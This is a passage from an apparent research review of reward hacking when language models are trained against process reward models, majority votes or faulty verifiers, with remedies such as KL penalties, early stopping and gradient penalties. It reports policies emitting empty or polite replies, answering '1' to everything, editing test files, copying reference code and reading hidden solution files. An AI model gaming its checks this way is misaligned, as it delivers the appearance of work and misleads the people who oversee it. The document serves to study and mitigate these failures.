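The next exploit came from the baseline rather than the PRM. Cheng and colleagues first tried subtracting the group's average step score from every step of a solution. Under the minimum rule, a solution's total score no longer grows with its number of steps, but the total amount subtracted does. Suppose the other solutions in a group average 0.2 per step, and a one-step solution and an eight-step solution each total 0.8. At the first step, the one-step solution has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while the eight-step solution has 0.8 − 8 × 0.2 = −0.8.

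The software started a new step wherever it found a blank line, so the policy stopped writing blank lines and put its whole solution into one step. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the task is to find the median to the base of a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. The correct length is 30. The policy placed the corners at coordinates that contradict the given sides and reached √545, or about 23.3, all in a single block. The PRM therefore gave one score to the whole solution instead of scoring each part of the reasoning separately.

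Subtracting a single baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps removed this incentive. Cheng and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for this fix. Any other rule that gives more reward for fewer steps could bring the exploit back, because the policy still controls where steps begin and end.

### Empty replies

The minimum rule delayed the third exploit but did not prevent it. In every run that relied on the PRM alone, the policy eventually wrote replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. In the run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this happened at about step 270, when the PRM's reward rose and accuracy dropped sharply.

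Cheng and colleagues trace the exploit to the fact that a PRM scores each step from the question and the text so far, with no information about whether anything follows. A polite phrase or an opening remark is acceptable as one step among many, so it gets the same score when it is the whole reply. The Qwen PRM failed in the same way in the AIME experiment, which also used the minimum step score.

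Scoring a reply by its lowest step score encourages the policy to write too little. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a policy that has written one safe sentence cannot raise its score by continuing. Summing the step scores, if most are positive, has the opposite effect and encourages the policy to write too much. Requiring every reply to contain a final answer would rule out empty replies without using an answer key. However, the policy could then add a guess to its safe sentence, and the PRM would have to judge an answer with no working.

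The source of the PRM's labels also affects how quickly a policy exploits it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels with one trained on the same solutions, using a language model's judgements of where the first error lies in place of the human labels. The PRM with human labels was prone to rapid reward hacking. Reward hacking still occurred with the other PRM, but it was rarer and milder.

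### Repetition behind correct answers

The answer check did not prevent another failure. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with true answers for a tenth of the problems and doubled the weight of the PRM's scores. At step 361, some very long, repetitive replies ended in correct answers, so the answer check rewarded them. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply.

Cheng and colleagues tried using a program that detects repeated text to give these replies no reward. The policy then repeated itself in near-synonyms, which the program missed, and training still collapsed. The PRM did not give the replies lower scores either, and Cheng and colleagues point out that its training data contained no such text.

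### Tying step scores to the final answer

Zhang, Shan and colleagues changed the reward model itself, in a method called Conditional Reward Modeling. For each step t, their model estimates h(t), the probability that the reasoning goes wrong at that step given that it was sound until then. The probability that the whole solution is sound is the product of the terms 1 − h(t), and the reward for each step is the logarithm of its term:

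reward for step t = log(1 − h(t))

The rewards for a solution add up to the logarithm of its predicted chance of being correct. If three steps have error risks of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.5, their rewards are −0.02, −0.05 and −0.69. These total −0.76, which corresponds to a 47% chance of a correct answer. No step's reward can be above zero, so repeating steps cannot raise the total.

The logarithm of the product of an ordinary PRM's scores would be a total of the same form, but this reward model is trained differently. Training raises the product for solutions with correct final answers, lowers it for solutions with wrong ones, and also teaches the model to locate the first error. A solution with an early mistake should therefore not be able to regain a high score through a later step.

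Two comparisons suggest that the method needs both the logarithm and the new training. In one, Zhang, Shan and colleagues took the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores, and in the other they kept their own reward model but used 1 − h(t) directly as the reward. Both policies learned to write very short replies, and each scored 71.4% on MATH500, against 77.8% for the full method. The short replies are easy to explain with the ordinary PRM, where an extra step could only lower the total reward, but harder to explain with 1 − h(t), where each extra step adds to it.

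In theory, the full method also allows empty replies. A harmless opening is unlikely to be where the reasoning goes wrong, so the policy would receive almost no penalty for it. But in the reported run, the policy remained stable and its replies increasingly included checks of earlier steps. Zhang, Shan and colleagues attribute this to the link to the final answer, but that link doesn't explain why the policy kept solving problems instead of stopping after a safe sentence.

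This experiment comes closest to easy-to-hard training. The reward model's labels came from GSM8K and MATH problems, the policy trained on a separate set of 57,000 problems without using their answers, and the hardest test was AIME. Zhang, Shan and colleagues did not vary the difficulty gap between the reward model's problems and the policy's, so the effect of that gap remains unknown.

### Accuracy with and without the repairs

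The table compares each repair with an unrepaired run and with training on true answers alone. All figures are percentages. The policy is Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct in the first row and Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the others.

| Repair | Test | Starting policy | PRM, no repair | PRM with repair | True answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip and Delta | MATH | 24.9 | 11.2 | 31.4 | 30.6 |
| Minimum rule | average of five tests | 39.5 | about 30 | 49.3 | 48.3 |
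| Conditional Reward Modeling | MATH500 | | 71.6 | 77.8 | 76.2 |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | AIME 2024 | | 10.0 | 43.3 | 30.0 |

In the first row, every trained policy was also rewarded for matching the true answer. Unrepaired PRM scores pushed accuracy well below its starting level after one pass through the data. Standardizing the scores, as in DeepSeekMath, only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five. With both repairs, the PRM added less than one point to the accuracy achieved with true answers alone. An ORM added nothing but didn't cause a collapse, since extra steps earn no extra reward. Where true answers exist, such small gains are a reason to limit the PRM's role, for instance by calling it only when every attempt at a problem fails.

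The runs using the minimum rule are better evidence that a PRM can train a policy without true answers. Average accuracy rose by almost ten points, slightly more than with true answers, and the policy reached the same MATH500 accuracy as the run on true answers in about 30% as many training steps. On OlympiadBench, accuracy rose from 35.1% to 44.7%, although all the PRM's labels came from MATH. But Cheng and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, report each run's best checkpoint, and finding it requires trusted answers. The policies trained only on the PRM also later collapsed into empty replies.

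The table lacks a starting accuracy for Conditional Reward Modeling, but Cheng and colleagues measured the same Qwen model at 71.8% on MATH500. Training on the ordinary PRM therefore brought no improvement on that benchmark, while training on the repaired version added about six points. The gaps on AIME are larger, but they come from only 30 problems, of which the model solved 13 when trained on the repaired version, 9 with true answers, and 3 with the ordinary PRM. Adding true answers to Conditional Reward Modeling reduced the number solved from 13 to 10, so its lead of four problems over true answers alone could easily be chance.

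## Experiments that vary problem difficulty or plant errors in the reward

None of the PRM runs held the reward fixed while varying the difficulty of the policy's problems, so they can't show how much difficulty contributes to failure. Other experiments isolate one cause at a time, either by using the same kind of reward on easier and harder problems or by adding a known mistake to a reliable checker and tracking how the policy responds. None uses a reward model trained on easy problems, but together they narrow down which of such a model's errors would matter.

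### A policy rewarded for agreeing with itself

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without an answer key or a reward model. The policy wrote 32 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer among the 32, and 0 otherwise. They ran this on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from AIME contests between 1983 and 2023, and 17,398 from DAPO, which is harder than MATH and comes mostly from a competition-training website. They measured accuracy on three contests outside the training data.

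A majority vote is a good substitute for the right answer only if the policy gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. Suppose 16 of the 32 attempts are correct and the rest all give different answers. The vote then rewards exactly the correct attempts, so J, which measures how well a reward separates correct from wrong solutions, is 1. On a harder problem, 6 of the 32 attempts might be correct while 10 share one wrong answer. The vote then rewards those 10 and none of the 6, and J is −0.38.

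On DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked at about twice its starting level after roughly 400–600 updates, around the middle of the first pass through the dataset, which takes about 1,090 updates. Accuracy then fell sharply while the reward and the KL divergence both jumped. By update 1,200, the policy was answering 1 to every problem, along with a stretch of incoherent text. An answer that never changes always matches the majority, so the policy earned full reward whatever the problem was.

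On the MATH and AIME problems, training on votes worked about as well as training on true answers. Shafayat and colleagues report that accuracy also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes, or about 1,500 updates, although their detailed MATH results show only gains. The AIME run may have been too short to show a collapse, since ten passes over 919 problems take only about 575 updates, which is when the DAPO run was peaking. The AIME result therefore does not necessarily count against a link between difficulty and collapse, even though AIME problems are hard too.

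### Training on the easiest third

Shafayat and colleagues ran a more informative comparison within DAPO, training on only the easiest third of the problems. They selected these either by the starting model's pass rate, which requires true answers, or by how often its attempts agreed, which doesn't. Neither subset led to a collapse over three passes, and accuracy reached about the level of training on the whole set with true answers. Three passes over a third of the problems take as many updates as one pass over all of them, so the easy runs continued well beyond the point where the full run had peaked. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on the full set but not on the easy subsets. Shafayat and colleagues note that longer training could still cause a collapse.

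On the easy problems, the reward quickly approached 1 and settled at about 0.9. Switching to the same answer for every problem could therefore add at most about 0.1 per attempt, compared with 0.6 on a problem where only 40% of attempts agree. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the policy didn't discover the exploit because it had too little left to learn from the reward. If so, the easy problems prevented the exploit partly because training on them had nearly stopped.

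Repetition may confound the comparison between the easy and full runs. The policy saw each problem three times in the easy runs, but in the full run its accuracy began to fall before it had seen every problem once. Shafayat and colleagues also trained the policy on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. It settled on one answer per problem and its accuracy stayed high, because once all attempts at a problem agree, they have equal rewards and produce no further update. A policy that sees the same problems again can reach full agreement one problem at a time, whereas new problems favour a shortcut that works on all of them. Training on a random third of DAPO would separate the effect of difficulty from that of repetition.

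### Early stopping and frozen answers

One of the two other remedies Shafayat and colleagues tested was to hold out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with true answers, and stop training when accuracy on those problems peaked. The resulting policy was also close to its best on all the other tests, because accuracy on each peaked at nearly the same update.

A developer with labels only for easy problems could probably have caught this collapse too, since a policy that answers 1 to every problem also fails the easy ones. But the developer could not use those labels to detect a drop in performance confined to hard problems, like the one in Sun and colleagues' DPO run.

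For the other remedy, Shafayat and colleagues stored the starting model's majority answers and trained against that fixed list. Training remained stable, and accuracy was similar to that of the original method before it collapsed. Many of the stored answers must have been wrong, but each mistake applied to only one problem. If the list wrongly gives 36 as the answer to one problem, the policy is rewarded for answering 36 there but not on the next problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, in which researchers trained a policy entirely on a model's own wrong answers. Its accuracy on MATH500 ended nine points lower, but it did not collapse.

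Like the frozen list, a fixed reward model trained on easy problems doesn't change when the policy's behavior does. But it judges the text of a solution without a stored answer, so it can reward the same trick on every problem, as the live vote did. The study is therefore weak evidence about when or how such a reward model would fail. Its more general lesson is that a policy has more to gain from a shortcut when it earns little reward by solving the problems.

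### More cheating on harder tasks

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested the link between difficulty and cheating in existing models, without further training. They gave five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 Codex, text versions of three puzzles and access to a simulated file system. One hidden file contained the solution, and another contained the game's source code with a bug that a player could exploit. A program recorded whenever a model used either one.

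Each puzzle had five levels of difficulty. Wordle became harder with fewer guesses, the Tower of Hanoi with more discs, and the 15-puzzle with more shuffling. For most models and puzzles, the share of games with cheating rose with each level of difficulty. Each model played only ten games at each level of each puzzle, so the estimated shares have standard errors of up to 16 percentage points, but the pattern recurred across models and puzzles.

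When models played ten Wordle games in a row and could remember the earlier ones, they often played several before finding the hidden file, but once they had cheated, they nearly always cheated again. Explicit instructions not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found a similar pattern during training. Models learned to cheat in 60% of unmonitored runs on an easier set of coding problems, compared with 100% on a harder set.

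Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kevin* how training could produce this effect. They trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, rewarding programs that ran quickly and gave the same output as a reference implementation. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference implementation instead of writing its own. They argue that when a model can't write a correct program, the copies are probably the only attempts that earn any reward, and GRPO's normalization then reinforces them disproportionately.

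Baronio and colleagues switched to a 32-billion-parameter model, partly for this reason. The stronger model still found shortcuts, such as rewriting a program's trivial operations but not its compute-heavy ones, so the team also added stricter checks.

### Less cheating on a harder benchmark

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Countdown-Code*. They trained models on an arithmetic game in which the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both its solution file and the file containing the test. The reward depended on whether the test passed, while a separate program, not used in training, checked the arithmetic. In one example, a model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. After several failed attempts, it changed the target to what it believed its last expression equalled.

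Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems with a few visible tests. Many solutions now contained the expected outputs of those tests instead of a general method. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, 17–41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats, depending on the model. On the harder LeetCodeDataset, 10–14% were.

These percentages cover only solutions that passed the visible tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of these that cheated fell from 38% on HumanEval to 14% on LeetCodeDataset, so successful cheating must have become rarer by a larger factor than other passes did. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that cheating is harder to carry out on the harder benchmark. This is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in format and kind of problem, and the models did not train on either one.

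Two effects of difficulty could help explain the disagreement. Honest attempts succeed less often on harder problems, which gives any exploit that still works a greater advantage, but difficulty can also make the exploit less likely to work. An exploit that earns the reward half the time is worse than an honest attempt on a problem with a 60% pass rate and 25 times better on one with a 2% pass rate. If the exploit's success rate falls to 1% on the harder problem, it is worse than an honest attempt on both. In Roth and colleagues' puzzles, opening a file takes the same effort however many discs are on the tower, so only the first effect applies.

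Some exploits of a reward model require no mathematical skill, such as the one-sentence reply that earned full reward from the Qwen PRM. Others may require considerable skill, such as a false proof with a gap subtle enough to fool a reward model, and a weak policy might never produce one.

### Triggers planted in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained policies to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose this task because it has exact answers, which let them control every error. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO and gave the checker a different kind of error in each run. The accuracy figures in the table are the ones Gupta and Joshi report for this study. With an accurate checker, the policy finished at 85.6% accuracy.

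| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewards flipped at random | rises more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula layout | rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | rises, then stalls |
| Accepts any reply that contains "Certainly" | stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts any reply that contains "python" | collapses to 0.6% |

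The policy could avoid the wrongful rejections by dropping the layout that caused them, after which the checker's feedback was accurate. Wrongful acceptances were worse because the policy learned to exploit them. When the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting almost all of the policy's wrong answers by about update 50. Nearly all attempts then received the same reward, so the policy had almost nothing left to learn from.

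The two trigger words had different effects because the policy used them differently. It put "Certainly!" at the start of a reply and did the arithmetic as usual. With "python", it wrote a short program and made up the program's output. On the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of the correct 79.637. Every reward for the word "python" therefore also reinforced inventing an answer, and the policy lost its ability to do the sums.

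Egashira and colleagues found that a checker that accepted wrong answers unevenly around the correct one could cause a collapse, while one that accepted more wrong answers, but evenly, led only to a plateau. The overall error rate therefore didn't determine the outcome. One possible reason is that even acceptance still rewards aiming for the correct answer, while uneven acceptance rewards a consistent bias away from it.

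### When the policy finds a trigger

According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage in these experiments tracked the product of how often the trigger appeared at the start of training and its conditional advantage, which is roughly how much better than average an attempt scores when it contains the trigger. By that measure, a trigger with an advantage of 0.5 that appears in 10% of early attempts would do about as much damage as one with an advantage of 1 that appears in 5%.

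When a trigger earned the reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, because the conditional advantage was too low. But a policy that can reach 85.6% on these sums eventually earns more reward by calculating than by using such a trigger. On a problem with a 2% pass rate, using the same trigger would earn far more reward than an honest attempt. A trigger that is harmless on easy problems could therefore have a high conditional advantage on hard ones.

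Khalifa and colleagues' experiments show how much the starting frequency of cheating matters. They first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to exploit the editable test. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then cheated in 80–90% of attempts at their peak, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated. When they removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, its cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

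Easy-to-hard training could raise the starting frequency in a similar way. In Sun and colleagues' PRM800K runs, the policy and the PRM both learned from solutions generated by the same early version of GPT-4. If the PRM learned to overrate some feature of those solutions, the policy would probably have produced that feature often from the start.

Chance also affects whether a policy finds a trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs that trained on MATH problems with the same language model as judge and differed only in random seed. Five collapsed, mostly into empty replies that became permanent within about 170 steps. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is safe to train against.

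### Random errors in practice

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with randomly flipped rewards. After two passes through the data, the policy reached 20.8% accuracy with no flips. At a J of 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6% when most were wrongful acceptances.

The shortfall from 20.8% is compatible with their theory that random errors only slow learning, since a run at a J of 0.3 should take about three times as long and these runs had a fixed length. The formula also predicts part of the difference between the two kinds of error, because it makes the speed of learning proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the reward. If one evaluator rejects 60% of correct solutions and accepts 10% of wrong ones, and another rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 60% of wrong ones, both have a J of 0.3. But at a 15% pass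 rate, the stricter evaluator's rewards vary less, so the policy should learn about 36% faster with it, and at a 2% pass rate almost 60% faster. So on hard problems, even purely random errors should slow learning more when they are wrongful acceptances than when they are wrongful rejections.

Random errors are sometimes more harmful. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. At that error rate, J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) was still 0.4, for which the theory predicts only slower learning.

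Rad and colleagues' equations also suggest a way to tell whether a policy is exploiting its evaluator. When J is positive and the errors are random, the wrong attempts at a problem should spread out over many different mistakes during training, but when J is negative, the most common mistake should take over. Wrong solutions that grow more alike would therefore be a warning sign, and a developer could look for it without knowing the correct answers.

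### Lenient and strict evaluators

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares evaluators that score too generously with evaluators that score too harshly. The task is to explain the decisions of access-control programs, which allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the main experiments, has to cite the features that determined the decision. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, a program can work out exactly which features mattered. An explanation's true score falls if it omits a decisive feature or cites an irrelevant one.

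The policy started with a true score of 0.731. The table shows its score after 150 updates against each evaluator, with two figures where the experiment used two random seeds.

| Evaluator used in training | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Requires only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Penalizes missing features but not irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
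| Checks only the allow-or-block answer | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.641 |
| Uses access rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |

The evaluators in the second and third rows do not penalize citing extra features, so the policy cited more of them. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three mattered. The evaluator in the second row gave the trained policy 0.940 on new cases, while the policy's true score was 0.667.

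Checking only the allow-or-block answer failed for a different reason. The policy almost always got that answer right, so all the attempts in a group earned the same reward, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 updates. Random misreading did more damage here than random errors usually do in mathematics, partly because a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features affects about 80% of explanations.

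By the end of training, the evaluator with the missing rule scored explanations more than 0.3 too low on average. This did no measurable harm because the evaluator still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

The paper summarizes the results with a formula fitted to the main set of runs:

damage ≈ β · s · u

Damage is the true score lost relative to training with the exact evaluator. The predicted damage is β × s × u, where the selection error s is the probability that the evaluator prefers the worse of two explanations, and u is the share of updates in which the rewards within a group differ. The coefficient β was 1.81 for lenient evaluators and 0.77 for strict ones. If s is 0.2 and u is 0.5, the predicted damage is 0.18 for a lenient evaluator and 0.08 for a strict one.

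The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. In a second implementation with different settings and a different model, the evaluator in the table's second row caused damage in all ten comparisons, and in seven of them the damage was clearly larger than the statistical error. But the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. Lenient errors were again more harmful, with a ratio of 3.2, although the 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

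A policy also needed some ability to exploit a lenient evaluator. The damage was indistinguishable from zero with a Phi-3.5-mini policy that started at a score of 0.672, but it rose to 0.087 after more fine-tuning raised the starting score to 0.764, with nothing else changed. This fits Khalifa and colleagues' explanation that weaker policies can't carry out some exploits, and it means that a reward model that seems safe with one policy may fail with a better one.

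### Errors that would make easy-to-hard training fail

Training probably collapses only if the easy-trained reward model accepts wrong solutions because of a feature that the policy can add to its solution to almost any problem. The policy must also produce that feature occasionally at the start of training, and solutions containing it must score better than honest attempts. Hard problems make this last condition easy to meet, since honest attempts rarely succeed. The effect on accuracy then depends on whether the feature replaces real work. Accuracy stalls if the feature can appear alongside the work, as an opening word can, but the policy loses skills it already had if an invented output or an empty reply replaces the work.

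Such a reward model may be just as accurate on hard problems as on easy ones. The same trigger might work at every difficulty level, but the policy might not use it until it reaches problems it can't solve. Developers could use their labels for easy problems to look for such triggers, for instance by adding suspicious features to solutions they know are wrong. They couldn't use this test to find a trigger that works only on hard problems.

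Training could also fail without any trigger if the reward model scored a common mistake above the correct answer on most hard problems. J would then be negative on those problems. Rejecting correct solutions is less dangerous, because it prevents learning only on problems where the reward model rejects nearly all of them.

None of these experiments planted an error only on hard problems while keeping the reward accurate on easy ones, which is the case that matters most for easy-to-hard training. Accurate rewards on easy problems might discourage the policy from using the trigger on all problems. Or the policy might learn to use it only on problems that look hard, and its accuracy on easy problems would then not reveal this.

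## Trials of KL penalties, early stopping and ensembles

Some remedies for overoptimization don't change the reward model's training data. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, early stopping limits how long it trains, and an ensemble replaces the single reward model with several. Most trials of these remedies used general instructions, summaries or grade-school mathematics, so conclusions about easy-to-hard training are partly inferred.

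### Whether a KL penalty does more than stop training early

Lambert calls the KL penalty the main way to control overoptimization in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by repeating a run with several penalty weights, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given distance from the starting model, the policy had the same true reward whatever the penalty weight. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving away sooner, and affected true reward much as early stopping does.

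At the same KL distance from the initial policy, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the proxy reward but no higher on true reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that penalized training must therefore produce a different policy, even if its true reward is no different. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings.

Later results vary with the kind of reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K. The reward in some runs came from a rule that compared the answer with the key, and in others from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that saw the true answer and graded the solution from 1 to 5. The table gives final accuracy in percent, and its last row shows the gradient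 penalty they propose as an alternative.

| Training | 0.5B policy, rule | 1.5B policy, rule | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing, but it improved the smaller one by only 3.5 points, about as much as results varied between runs. With the reliable rule, it lowered the smaller policy's performance by eight points. A KL penalty was therefore worth using only when the evaluator was easy to exploit, and even then it helped much less in the run that started at 3% accuracy.

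A KL penalty doesn't always help against an exploitable evaluator. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained policies against those judges. With a judge that scored without reasoning, they tried KL penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and every run showed similar reward hacking. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that a KL penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization of a single reward model but significantly reduced the policy's final quality.

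### What it costs to learn a hard problem

The KL penalty charges more for learning hard problems than easy ones. Suppose training raises the share of correct solutions to a problem from a to b. The KL divergence, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, is then at least

b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − a))

The policy achieves this minimum if it raises the probabilities of all correct solutions by one factor and lowers those of all wrong ones by another. Any further change, for instance in wording, increases the KL divergence. Raising the share of correct solutions from 50% to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.37 nats, while raising it from 1% to 90% requires at least 3.8, about ten times as much.

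Whether the policy diverges this far from its starting point depends on the penalty weight β. If correct solutions get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct solution by exp(1/β). Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by 9, which requires a β of at most 0.46. Raising it from 1% to 90% multiplies the odds by 891, which requires a β of at most 0.15. With a β of 0.46, the success rate on a problem that starts at 1% rises only to about 8%.

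A looser penalty also lets the policy exploit the reward model more. Suppose 5% of the starting policy's attempts at each problem are wrong but contain something that earns full reward. The table shows the optimal policy's shares of correct and exploiting solutions.

| β | Easier problem: correct | Easier problem: exploit | Hard problem: correct | Hard problem: exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 50% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
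| 1 | 70% | 7% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 8% | 5% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9% | 15% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% | 17% | 83% |

Correct solutions displace the exploit at every KL penalty weight β on the easier problem, but no weight gives a good result on the hard one. There, a β of 1 keeps the exploit at 12% but almost prevents learning, and with a β of 0.1 the exploit gets most of the probability.

The exploit stays five times as common as the correct solution throughout. The reason, shown in *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, is that the optimal policy changes the initial ratio between two outputs' probabilities only if their proxy rewards differ.

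Experiments mostly use much smaller KL weights than those in the table. Sun and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.002 in their easy-to-hard runs. At 0.01, a reward difference of 1 allows the odds to grow by a factor of exp(100), which would permit any exploit the policy is likely to sample. Such a weak penalty can still slow the policy's changes enough that a run of fixed length ends before an exploit takes over, in which case it would again act as a form of early stopping.

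GRPO weakens the penalty further on hard problems, because it usually divides the reward differences by their standard deviation but doesn't rescale the penalty. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 at a 50% pass rate and about 0.1 at a 1% pass rate. At the start of training, reward therefore counts about five times as much relative to the penalty on the harder problem, which reinforces both the correct solution and the exploit more strongly.

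### Changing what the penalty measures

Resetting the reference model to the current policy at intervals lets the policy move further from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues used resets on a Reddit summarization task and raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy did not benefit (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them).

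Resets would also help the policy learn hard problems despite the KL penalty. With a β of 0.46 and an accurate reward, the success rate on the problem that started at 1% would reach about 8% in the first stage, 45% after one reset and 88% after two. But an exploit that earns the same reward would grow just as fast. Ackermann and colleagues show that, in theory, i stages of training have the same optimum as a single stage with a penalty i times weaker. In practice, weakening the penalty did not match the resets, so they attribute the benefit to how training settles between resets.

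This led them to the gradient penalty, which subtracts from the objective a multiple of the gradient's squared size. The gradient measures how steeply the proxy reward changes as the policy's parameters change. They argue that true quality should differ little between similar answers, so a narrow peak in the proxy reward is probably a mistake. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty in all four columns of the accuracy table and added only about a tenth of a second to training steps that took more than seven seconds.

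Ackermann and colleagues caution that their method could favour a mistake that covers a broad, flat region. Some PRM exploits may be mistakes of this kind. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." both scored well, so the policy could change its wording considerably without losing reward.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead measures distance in the reward model's internal features, and penalizes outputs whose features are unusual among those of the starting policy's outputs. This could catch an exploit that is close to the starting policy in KL but has unusual features. However, if the reward model was trained on easy problems, correct solutions to hard problems might also have unusual features, and the penalty would then discourage them.

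### The labels that early stopping needs

Early stopping works if the developer can measure when true accuracy peaks. In easy-to-hard training, only the easy problems have labels, and accuracy on them may peak at a different time than accuracy on the hard ones. Shafayat and colleagues' self-training run was a favourable case because accuracy peaked at nearly the same update on every test. Sun and colleagues picked their DPO checkpoint using labels from all difficulty levels, but its accuracy was still above the starting level on easy problems and below it on hard ones.

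Ackermann and colleagues found a more gradual split. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on MATH with a rule-based reward and no penalty, and grouped the test problems by the starting model's accuracy on problems of the same topic and level. The table gives accuracy in percent at three points in training.

| Starting model's accuracy on similar problems | Step 0 | Step 250 | Step 1,000 |
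|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 11.7 | 15.2 | 14.3 |
| 20–40% | 31.9 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| 40–60% | 49.1 | 57.7 | 56.2 |
| 60–80% | 68.0 | 76.2 | 73.9 |
| Above 80% | 83.0 | 87.0 | 87.9 |

Every group improved up to step 250, and then all but the easiest declined. A developer with labels for only the easiest group would have had no reason to stop training. The declines were only one to two points, but they occurred even though the reward came from a rule that checked answers against the correct ones. A reward model trained on easy problems would add its own mistakes on the harder groups.

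Early stopping based on easy labels could also end a run too soon. Learning is much slower at low pass rates, so when accuracy on easy problems levels off, the policy may have barely begun to learn the hard ones.

Another option is to stop training at a fixed KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true reward at almost the same divergence, so a stopping point found with one policy might suit another. But they did not vary problem difficulty. A divergence of 0.4 nats is enough to raise the success rate on an easier problem from 50% to 90%, but far too little to reach 90% on a problem that starts at 1%.

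The same weakness affects tests of finished models. Lambert recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI shipped a version of GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything users said, and withdrew it within days. The model had done well on offline benchmarks and in comparisons by users. Some expert testers thought it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked this behaviour.

### Warning signs that need no labels

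Sudden changes in training metrics sometimes reveal an exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, using rewards from a language model trained to check answers. Late in training, the reward surged because the policy had found weaknesses in the checker. Gupta and Joshi report that the reward began to outpace true accuracy at about step 450. Shafayat and colleagues saw the reward and the KL divergence jump together when their policy began giving the same answer to every problem.

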